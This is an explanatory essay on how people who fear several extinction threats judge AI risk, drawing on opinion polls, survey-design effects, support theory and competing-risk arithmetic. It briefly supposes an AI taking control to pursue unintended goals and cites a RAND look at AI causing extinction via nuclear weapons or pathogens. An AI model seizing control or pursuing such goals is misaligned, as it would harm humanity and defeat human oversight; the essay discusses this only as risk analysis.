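# How people who expect several extinction threats judge any single one

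## What does it mean to discount one extinction threat because of others?

The causes of human extinction most often debated in public are nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and artificial intelligence, and many people fear more than one. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have each studied part of how such people judge a single threat. Expecting other catastrophes might make that threat seem less pressing, or it might make everything seem more dangerous.

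Someone who has believed for years that climate change or nuclear war will end humanity might shrug at a warning about AI, such as the one in September 2026 from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic. Coxon thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an Indian Express editorial from that month, describes the dismissive attitude with some irony. On this view, AI "could well destroy humanity", but it "just needs to get in line", because doomsday is old news after nuclear weapons, heat waves and melting glaciers.

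Someone who shrugs at AI extinction because other threats exist may be discounting it in any of three ways. They may think it less likely than they otherwise would. They may think preventing it is worth less, because something else will kill us all anyway. Or they may rank AI lower on a list of worries that was already long. People easily confuse these, but each can happen without the others.

The easiest form of discounting to find in print is giving a threat a lower probability. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 essay in The American Conservative, the writer recalls hiding under a school desk in drills for a Soviet attack, then hearing about nuclear winter, then about climate change. A lifetime of such warnings has left the writer "a little skeptical" about AI. Yet the essay ends with a call to think "deeply and seriously" about what comes next, so the writer has not decided that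 prevention is worthless or can wait. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives a longer list of failed prophecies, including Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

Both writers argue from predicted catastrophes that did not happen. Someone who still expects those catastrophes has a different reason to lower their estimate for AI, because if a nuclear war kills everyone in 2040, AI cannot cause extinction in 2050. Suppose this person gives AI a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity if nothing else does so first, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something else will. The chance that AI is the cause is then 8 per cent, a reduction that hardly justifies dismissing the threat.

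The value of preventing a threat can fall while its probability stays the same. Suppose a woman is sure that climate change will end humanity in twenty years and that nobody can stop it. She may find AI as dangerous as Coxon does, but she would expect preventing an AI catastrophe to add at most twenty years of human life. AI might even stay at the top of her list, as the one threat she thinks anyone can still do something about. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes the general point about work against biological threats. Such work cannot reduce the other risks, so the higher those are, the fewer future years of human life it can be expected to add. "Value" here has to mean the value of removing a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point. Otherwise anyone who thought a threat less likely would automatically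 seem to value its prevention less.

People can also give a threat lower priority without thinking it less likely or less worth preventing. A government adviser might put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent and think preventing it worth almost any sum, but still spend the week on nuclear weapons because a war looks closer and there isn't time for both. A poll in which people rank threats therefore cannot show whether those who put AI last think extinction from it is unlikely or have other things to deal with first.

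### Two things that are not discounting

Economists use "discounting" to mean giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. A child who takes one marshmallow now instead of two in fifteen minutes is discounting in this sense, which doesn't involve comparing threats.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) model people who face, in each period, a constant chance *m* of dying and a constant chance *M* that humanity ends. To a selfish person, a benefit *t* periods away has the weight (1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t*, so either danger makes the person less patient. Someone who cares about descendants can offset *m*, because children replace the dead, but nothing offsets *M*. For a family line of constant size, the discount rate is therefore *M*. If *M* is 1 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away keeps about 61 per cent of its weight, and if *M* is 2 per cent,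 it keeps about 36 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in avoiding it.

This is a theoretical result about patience toward the future as a whole, and its *M* covers every cause of extinction at once. The model does not address whether expecting nuclear war changes what a person thinks about AI in particular.

A low estimate is not discounting either, if the reasons for it concern the threat itself. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", partly because of the physical limits such a system would have to overcome. The strength of that argument does not depend on whether nuclear weapons exist.

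### The threats and the terms

Extinction risk is the chance that a given cause, or all causes together, ends the human species within a stated period. The period matters because a risk of 1 per cent a year is much higher than 1 per cent a century. Existential risk is wider, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Growiec and Prettner quote, also covers outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. An AI that permanently took power but left people alive would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Most polls cover only extinction.

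Background risk is the combined chance of extinction from every threat other than the one under discussion. When the subject is AI, for example, it includes the risk from nuclear war. Some authors use the term only for the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

*Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Nuclear war might do this if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Climate change might pass tipping points after which warming causes further warming, for instance as thawing permafrost releases methane. A pandemic would have to be far deadlier than COVID-19, and could start with a natural pathogen, a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack. AI might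 end humanity by accident, through misuse, or by taking control to pursue goals its makers did not intend.

These threats overlap. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, described in Scientific American how a small team there examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team judged that this would be very hard for an AI to do. But if an AI could use nuclear weapons, then someone who fears those weapons has a reason to fear AI more.

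### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is the best-known attempt to place AI among the older threats. It says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS, a non-profit organisation, hoped a short statement would open up discussion, because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI. It also wanted to create common knowledge by showing experts who took these risks seriously how many others did.

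The Center for AI Safety announced its statement on extinction risk from AI on 30 May 2023. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who had spent their careers on other dangers also signed, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Their concern about those dangers evidently did not stop them from taking the risk from AI seriously. Because the signatories chose to sign, the list cannot show how common this is.

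The CAIS statement calls AI risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't rank them or give a probability, so a person can agree with it and still think AI is the least of the three dangers. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, used the older threats as precedents. He said that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had managed to cooperate on nuclear weapons, so they could prepare for AI too. Someone who already feels surrounded by catastrophes may take the same comparison to mean that there is now one more.

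### How bad people think extinction is

The value of preventing extinction depends on how bad it would be, and until 2019 nobody had tested how bad the public thinks it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, and about 78 per cent called human extinction bad. Participants averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented. They also leaned towards funding prevention ahead of areas such as education and health care.

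The researchers then tested a prediction by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He thought that going from 80 per cent of people killed to everyone killed was a worse step than going from nobody killed to 80 per cent, and he expected most people to disagree. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and those who did then judged which step was worse. The first step is worse if deaths are what counts, since it adds four times as many, but the second is worse if the loss of humanity's whole future counts for more.

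They did. The table gives the percentage who found the second step worse, for the plain question and for the versions randomly assigned to other participants.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – | – |
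| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long, very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and his colleagues think that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel for the victims, and that they don't consider the long-term future unless prompted. The zebra and sterility versions fit this account, though in the American sample the effect of sterility was too small to rule out chance. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post on the experiments, Schubert (2019) describes lay views on the subject as relatively unstable. That seems right, since a reminder only a few sentences long doubled the British figure.

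None of this tests discounting, because the researchers replaced the nuclear war in Parfit's example with an unnamed "catastrophe" and mentioned no other threat. But the result does bear on the value of prevention. Thorstad argues that background risk makes a long future improbable, so there is less for prevention to save. A person who cares mainly about the people alive today has much less reason to discount on that ground, because stopping an AI catastrophe next year would save those people whatever happens in the next century. Only a background threat that they expected soon would greatly reduce the value of stopping it. A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), extends the research to how likely and how important people think extinction is.

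### What would count as direct evidence

Suppose a survey finds that people who fear nuclear war worry less than average about AI. They might also be older or follow different news, and either difference could explain the pattern. The opposite finding would be no easier to interpret, because a gloomy person may give every threat a high rating.

Direct evidence of discounting requires changing what people believe about the other threats and then measuring their response to one. An experimenter could randomly assign half the participants to read good evidence that nuclear war is more likely to end humanity than they had thought, and the other half to read a neutral text. After checking that the first group's belief about nuclear war had changed, the experimenter would ask both groups how likely AI is to cause extinction if nothing else does first, how much they would pay to cut that chance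 by one percentage point, and how urgent the threat from AI is. Participants should rate urgency on a separate scale for AI rather than rank the threats, because moving nuclear war up a ranking could push AI down even if nobody had become less worried about it.

Such an experiment is feasible, since Schubert and colleagues shifted people's judgments of extinction with a text of only a few sentences. The closest study using the CAIS statement is a survey by Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a talk at Harvard that advanced AI threatens extinction, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.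 The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, and agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

The survey shows that people can revise their view of AI within about an hour, at least if they chose to attend an event about it. But the event and the questions were both about AI. To test discounting, Soares would have had to lecture on nuclear war, ask the same questions about AI, and compare the answers with those of a group that heard a different talk.

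The answers might well move the other way. Psychologists have proposed that worry is limited, so that more worry about one threat leaves less for others (the "finite pool of worry"), but also that worry spreads from one threat to the next ("affect generalisation"). If it spreads, a person who learns to fear nuclear war will fear AI more. The Hinternet's September 2026 essay *On Doomerism* suggests something similar, that doomerism may be "a generic condition" of the present which attaches itself to one object after another. The essayist does not settle whether each new object replaces the last or joins it, and argues that war is the one threat that might deserve the feeling. The two effects could also occur together, since a reader newly frightened of nuclear war might think AI extinction more likely than before and still rank it lower among the threats.

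## How many extinction threats do people expect, and where does AI rank?

AI usually comes fourth or fifth when pollsters ask people what might end humanity, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Many people fear several of these at once. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans to rate their concern about nine possible causes of extinction, one at a time. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned add up to 418 per cent, so respondents were concerned about four of the nine causes on average.

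Polls about extinction threats don't directly test whether people who expect several threats discount any single one, but they can show how many threats a person fears and whether people who fear one tend to fear others. They can also wrongly suggest discounting, because some questions don't let a person who fears every threat mention AI.

### The rankings

In August 2025 YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 American adults a list of eleven causes and asked them to select up to three as the most likely to lead to human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth with 16 per cent, one point ahead of a volcano or tsunami and five ahead of the bees dying out. Among people under 30, 21 per cent chose AI, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

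AI also ranked low when people could choose only one threat. El Baz and Park, in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, report on a September 2023 survey of 3,242 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a US think tank. Asked which of five threats to humanity concerned them most, 37 per cent chose nuclear war, 30 per cent climate change, 16 per cent a pandemic and 14 per cent AI, with an asteroid strike last. In another American survey that year, about 4 per cent picked AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, and 42 per cent picked nuclear war.

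In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, report a survey of 1,452 British adults, carried out between 31 July and 2 August 2024. They asked people to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. There was no list to choose from, so the question did not suggest AI to people who might never have thought of it. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI. Climate change came up most, at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42), pandemics (37) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25). The researchers counted people who wrote just "war" separately from those who mentioned nuclear weapons. When the two groups are combined, war is the most common answer, at 75 per cent.

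The highest figure for AI in any of these surveys comes from a much milder question. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. *Existential threats*, the group's summary of the results, reports that 60 per cent saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71 per cent for pandemics and 76 per cent for climate change. A threat can be significant without endangering the species, and some respondents may have been thinking of jobs, since 81 per cent were worried about losing them to automation. The summary uses a different measure for nuclear weapons, which 58 per cent called a source of insecurity, so these figures don't show that people fear AI more than nuclear war.

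The table gives the percentages for the four main threats.

| Survey | What people did | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Baz and Park, US, September 2023 | Chose the one threat that concerned them most | 37 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Selected up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 55 | 34 | 26 | 16 |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Wrote down three likeliest causes of extinction | 42 | 58 | 37 | 9 |
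| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated their concern about each cause of extinction | 66 | 52 | 53 | 46 |
| The Elders, five countries, August 2024 | Judged whether each is a significant threat | – | 76 | 71 | 60 |

The order of the threats is fairly stable. In every row, AI ranks last among the threats shown, though its percentage ranges from 9% to 60%.

### Has AI moved up since 2023?

In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 45 per cent were concerned about extinction from AI (18 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned), and another 18 per cent weren't sure. The share who were concerned had hardly changed from 46 per cent in April 2023.

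Since 2023, concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put it at 61 per cent among liberals, up from 42 per cent in 2023, and at 44 per cent among conservatives, down one point. Liberals have also become more worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of liberal Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 45 per cent in 2023. Among conservative Republicans, that share fell by 14 points over the same period. Concern about extinction barely changed among conservatives as a whole, so it does not simply follow people's general attitude to AI.

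Democrats are also far more likely than Republicans to expect extinction from climate change. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans selected it. Yet fear of AI grew by 19 points on the American left, which would be surprising if fearing climate change made people much less likely to fear AI. This isn't conclusive, because liberals might fear AI even more if they weren't thinking about climate change.

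Other wordings produce very different totals. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of voters think extinction from AI is likely. In a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

AI has also climbed in the Chapman University Survey of American Fears, an annual poll that ranks fears by the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid". Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that in the 2026 results, AI harming the political process ranked third, at 51.9 per cent, and 49.7 per cent feared that AI would hurt the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that Americans are now more afraid of AI than of climate change. That is true of these two fears,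 but two others, that AI will replace people at work and that it will damage personal relationships, ranked just below climate change.

None of the four is a fear of extinction, and a high rank can come with a modest level of fear. A share of 51.9 per cent would have come thirteenth on the previous year's list, in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025). Several of the leading fears were more common in 2025, when 69.1 per cent feared corrupt officials, against 61.1 per cent in 2026. The 2026 survey also added questions about AI, which gave AI more chances to reach the top ten. The margin of error is almost four points, so the order of the fears from third to tenth place is very uncertain.

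Another reason not to treat the Chapman results as a measure of extinction fears is that people who fear AI's effect on politics may not be the same people who fear that it will kill everyone. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey of 1,221 adults in April 2026, found that 46 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, however, 63 per cent of people who used AI somewhat or very often were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with only 37 per cent of those who never used it. The three years between the polls limit this comparison.

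### How a limit on answers makes threats compete

Suppose a man thinks nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI could all easily end humanity, and he thinks AI is the least likely of the four to do so. If a poll allows only three answers, he will leave AI out, and he will look the same in the results as someone who thinks AI is harmless.

Quite a few people may be in his position. The selections in YouGov's 2025 poll add up to about 208 per cent, and a tenth of respondents answered "don't know", so the rest selected about 2.3 causes on average. Since the limit was three, at least three in ten of them must have selected three. Some of these people might also have selected AI if YouGov had allowed more choices.

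The limit matters most when comparing groups. In the Chicago Council's survey, where people could choose only one threat, 22 per cent of Republicans and 7 per cent of Democrats chose AI. Half the Democrats chose climate change, compared with 9 per cent of Republicans. Because each person had only one choice, these figures don't show whether Democrats discounted AI because they feared climate change so much.

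The gap shrinks when people aren't limited to one answer. When YouGov allowed up to three choices in 2025, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats selected AI, a difference small enough to be chance. When YouGov asked about AI separately in 2023, the year of the Chicago Council's survey, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals were concerned about it ending humanity. Liberals and Democrats are not identical groups, and the questions differ in other ways. Even so, most of the fifteen-point gap probably arose because Democrats used their only answer for climate change.

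Elsey and Moss suspected something similar in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to mention AI. This surprised them because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. They suggest that these voters may have had an answer space left for AI because they seldom wrote down climate change.

Asking people to choose threats from a list can also exaggerate how likely they think each one is. In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,126 Americans how likely various effects of climate change were, and a quarter thought it very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Four months earlier, 34 per cent had selected climate change from a list as one of the most likely causes. Someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive could still select climate change as one of the main dangers. A change in opinion may also explain part of the difference,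 because Republicans became less likely during 2025 to expect serious damage from climate change.

In 2023, about 4 per cent of Americans thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that it would be the cause. These figures are compatible, because a woman who worries about AI but thinks nuclear war more likely is counted only in the second group. We can't tell from her choice of nuclear war whether she would worry more about AI if nuclear weapons did not exist.

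An open question avoids prompting people with a list, but it measures which causes come to mind. Elsey and Moss compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British adults could select up to three causes. In that poll, 38 per cent selected climate change, compared with 58 per cent who named it when they had to think of the causes themselves. One would expect a higher figure, because nearly everyone filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents selected about two causes each. Yet only 9 per cent named AI, compared with 17 per cent in the YouGov poll. Earlier open questions by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, produced similar figures for AI, about 7 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the Netherlands.

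Elsey and Moss tentatively suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible once someone mentions it but not think of it unprompted, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Neither explanation involves people discounting the risk from AI because they expect other threats. A person who writes "war, climate, disease" in two minutes may never have compared AI with anything.

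### What people mean by "concerned"

Separate ratings solve the problem of competition, but YouGov's rating question is ambiguous, as a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum points out under the title *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. The question asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". People may answer with how worried they are, given how likely they think it is, or with how terrible the outcome would be. On the second reading, somebody who puts the chance at one in a million could honestly answer "very concerned".

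In the 2023 poll, 62 per cent of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were concerned about it. At least a fifth of the public must therefore have thought it likely without being concerned. Perhaps they trust God's judgement or see no point in worrying. Some may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it, a possibility raised in the description of *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project on public views of extinction.

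For AI, 44 per cent think extinction is at least somewhat likely and 46 per cent are concerned, but these may not be the same people. A drop in concern about AI after a nuclear crisis could mean that people had come to think AI less dangerous, or only that they had stopped dwelling on it. Asking people whether they are concerned doesn't distinguish between these two forms of discounting.

### Why naming a cause raises concern

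Early in the 2023 poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66 per cent expressed concern about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and more than 43 per cent did so about each of AI, climate change and a pandemic. These answers are inconsistent, because concern about any one cause of extinction implies concern about extinction itself.

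YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, is a more general account. They argued that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, and that each description has some "support", the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If *s*(A) is the support for description A and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Naming the parts of an event tends to bring more evidence to mind than naming the whole. For instance, "death from natural causes" may not remind a person of heart disease, so it gets less support than a list of specific natural causes.

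Suppose one woman's support for "humanity dies out this century" is 1 and her support for "humanity survives" is 4, so she puts the chance of extinction at 1/5, or 20 per cent. A pollster asks her separately about nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI. Each threat brings its own pictures to mind and gets a support of 0.5, against 4.5 for the statement that it will not end humanity, so she puts each at 0.5/5, or 10 per cent. Her four answers add up to 40 per cent, but they should total no more than her original 20 per cent because humanity can die out only once.

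The same theory predicts an effect that would look like discounting. If the pollster asks the woman to divide 100 per cent among the four threats and survival, the question lists every alternative to AI, and each counts with its full support. AI then gets 0.5 out of a total of 6, or about 8 per cent, down from 10 per cent when she was asked about it alone. Her estimate falls because the question reminds her of threats such as nuclear war, although she has learned nothing new about them.

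YouGov's results fit the first prediction but are an imperfect test of it, because the company measured concern and support theory is about probability. The general question also came first, so people had been thinking about extinction for longer when they rated nuclear weapons. A more recent comparison is even weaker evidence. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 per cent of Americans in February and March 2026 were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45 per cent said this about AI alone. AI is a technology, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the second, but a four-point gap between two samples could easily be chance.

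Mentioning other threats does not seem to lower concern about AI, though the comparison is rough. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults only about extinction from AI, and 46 per cent were concerned. In the second poll, people rated AI alongside eight other causes, including nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and the figure was again 46 per cent.

YouGov made other changes at the same time. In the first poll, people had already read about a proposed pause in AI development and the "profound risks to society and humanity" that its supporters feared, which may have raised their concern. In the second, people who thought extinction from AI impossible skipped the question about concern. These changes should, if anything, have lowered the second poll's figure further, but they could have hidden a small effect in either direction, and YouGov didn't randomly assign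 people to the two versions. Still, merely mentioning other threats to people who already knew about them seems unlikely to cause a large drop in concern.

### Do the same people fear everything?

Counting how many threats each person reports can show whether people each fear a few threats or some fear everything and others nothing, which averages cannot show. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 10 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, and 17 per cent were not concerned about any.

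In a sample of 1,000, YouGov found about 100 people who feared all nine causes of extinction and about 170 who feared none. If the nine fears were unrelated, there would be perhaps one person who feared all nine and three who feared none. The share who feared all nine would be the product of the nine separate shares (0.66 for nuclear weapons, 0.66 for world war, 0.53 for a pandemic and so on), which is less than 0.1 per cent, and the share who feared none would be about 0.3 per cent. Some connection is inevitable because world war and nuclear weapons overlap, but leaving out world war only raises the expected shares to about 0.1 and 0.8 per cent.

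People who fear one extinction threat tend to fear others too. If each fear drove out the others, people would rarely fear nine threats at once, so this strong form of discounting seems unlikely. A weaker form, in which each fear only reduces the others, is still possible. Someone concerned about all nine threats might be "somewhat" concerned about AI, but "very" concerned about it if nuclear weapons didn't exist. Some of the pattern may also come from careless answers, because a bored respondent who ticks "somewhat concerned" for every threat counts as fearing them all.

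Age accounts for part of it too. Among adults under 30, 62 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, more than twice the share among those aged 65 and over. The gap for AI was almost as large, 60 per cent to 30, and YouGov found gaps of about that size for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion. But young and old were equally worried about nuclear weapons and world war. Across age groups, then, concern about AI rises with concern about climate change but has little relation to concern about nuclear war.

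Elsey and Moss looked for connections between threats in their British data. People could give at most three answers, so naming one threat left less room for others, which makes any two threats look less connected than they are. To correct for this, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times without changing how often each threat appeared or how many answers each person gave, then checked which pairs were named together more or less often than chance would produce. They also ran a second analysis that adjusted for the limit mathematically.

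The strongest links were negative. People who mentioned nuclear weapons were less likely to mention war in general, and people who mentioned climate change were less likely to mention pollution, probably just because they felt no need to write both. People who mentioned nuclear weapons were somewhat more likely to mention asteroids and other cosmic events. The researchers found no association they thought robust enough to emphasise, so there was no good evidence that naming a familiar threat made people less likely to name AI. They could have missed a modest effect, since only about one person in eleven mentioned AI. They recommend that future surveys ask people to rate every threat or estimate its probability.

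YouGov's figures for people who fear all nine causes or none measure concern, not whether people expect extinction. In its 2023 likelihood ratings, 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 44 per cent thought the same of AI, so at least 14 per cent must have thought both likely. The share would be about 31 per cent if the two beliefs were unrelated, and higher if people who held one were more likely to hold the other, as is the case with the concerns. Individual answers to a survey such as RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, which covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, could provide an actual count, provided the same people judged all six.

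## How much is it worth removing one risk when others remain, and do people judge this well?

People who expect several catastrophes have good reason to value preventing any one of them less, because humanity might escape that one and die of another. How much less depends on the size of the other risks. Someone who thinks nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI each have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity this century should value removing the AI risk about 27 per cent less than if AI were the only threat. This reduction is meaningful, but it hardly justifies ignoring AI.

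### The chance of surviving everything

Suppose humanity faces four extinction threats this century, one of them AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The calculation is simplest if the threats are independent, meaning that one striking does not change the chance that another will. The chance of surviving all four is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6 per cent. Removing the risk from AI raises it to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The gain is 7.3 percentage points rather than 10, because there was a 2.7 per cent chance that both AI and at least one other threat would have been fatal.

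Removing a risk *a* when the background risk is *b* raises the chance of survival by *a* × (1 − *b*). The table shows this increase for a 10 per cent risk from AI at different levels of background risk.

| Background risk (%) | Survival with the AI risk (%) | Survival without it (%) | Gain (points) | Proportional gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 27.1 (three other risks of 10%) | 65.6 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 11 |
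| 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 11 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Preventing an AI catastrophe is almost worthless only if something else is almost certain to kill everyone, and few specialists think that it is. Thorstad collects some of their estimates in *High risk, low reward*. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 per cent for extinction. Both totals include AI, so the risk from everything else is smaller. On either estimate, the other risks reduce the gain in survival from removing the AI risk by less than a fifth.

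The last column of the table never changes because removing a 10 per cent risk always multiplies the chance of survival by 1/0.9, whatever the other risks are. The gain in percentage points does depend on the other risks, and this matters when people compare the AI project with other uses of their money. If the background risk is 90 per cent, the project adds one point of survival instead of the ten it would add with no other risks. A new hospital starts to treat patients within a few years, so a high risk of extinction later in the century takes little away from its value, and it looks much better by comparison.

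When the choice is between removing a risk from AI and removing a 10 per cent risk of a deadly pandemic, the danger from nuclear war and climate change shrinks both gains by the same factor, so it gives no reason to prefer either project. Someone who thinks climate change will probably kill us all can consistently use that as a reason to spend money on a hospital instead, but not as a reason to move money from AI safety to nuclear disarmament.

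Removing one risk also makes it more valuable to remove the next. If humanity eliminates the four risks one after another, the first removal adds 7.3 points, the second 8.1, the third 9 and the last 10. Health economists have noticed that, similarly, a child saved from measles benefits more if she doesn't then die of malaria. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that judging a health programme only by its effect on the target disease may therefore greatly underestimate its benefits. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues add that because nobody can die twice, people will put resources only into the most immediate causes of death and will try to equalise the risks from different causes.

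Removing one extinction risk is worth more when the others are smaller, so good news about nuclear weapons is a reason to care more about AI. The same does not always hold for health spending. Chang, an economist who extended the theory, found that under some conditions investments against different causes of death become substitutes, so people who buy more of one want less of another.

### When the threats are connected

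Real threats are not independent, and the value of removing one depends on how they are connected. If two risks of 10 per cent each are independent, removing one raises the chance of survival from 81 to 90 per cent. If they can never both happen, removing one raises it from 80 to 90 per cent. If they would always happen together, removing one leaves it at 90 per cent, because the other would still happen in the same circumstances.

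Threats that share a cause are closer to that last case. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war between great powers, in which nuclear weapons and an engineered virus would each have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Without the war, neither is dangerous. Each threat then has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, and the overall chance of survival is 85 per cent. Eliminating nuclear weapons raises it to 90 per cent, a gain of 5 points. If the two risks were independent, the gain would be 9 points. Preventing the war adds 15 points. So a person who thinks the threats share a cause has more reason to discount work on any single threat, but also a strong reason to work on the cause.

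Sometimes work on one threat also reduces another, so the presence of the second threat makes the work more valuable. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives the example of a policy against nuclear terrorism that also helps to prevent bioterrorism. Similarly, if an AI could kill people with nuclear weapons, abolishing those weapons would make AI less dangerous. And if AI could lower the other risks, some people might accept some danger from AI in return.

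### How much future there is to save

The chance of surviving the century does not reflect when a catastrophe would happen. Suppose AI would otherwise kill everyone next year, and the other threats have a combined 90 per cent chance of doing so over the century, with the same chance every year. Preventing the AI catastrophe would give humanity only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the end of the century, but it would give people an average of 39 more years this century. That is most of the remaining life a middle-aged person could hope for even without these threats.

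The background risk matters much more for people who care about the distant future. Many of them believe that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same total extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth of human life if *r* is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand if *r* is 0.1 per cent.

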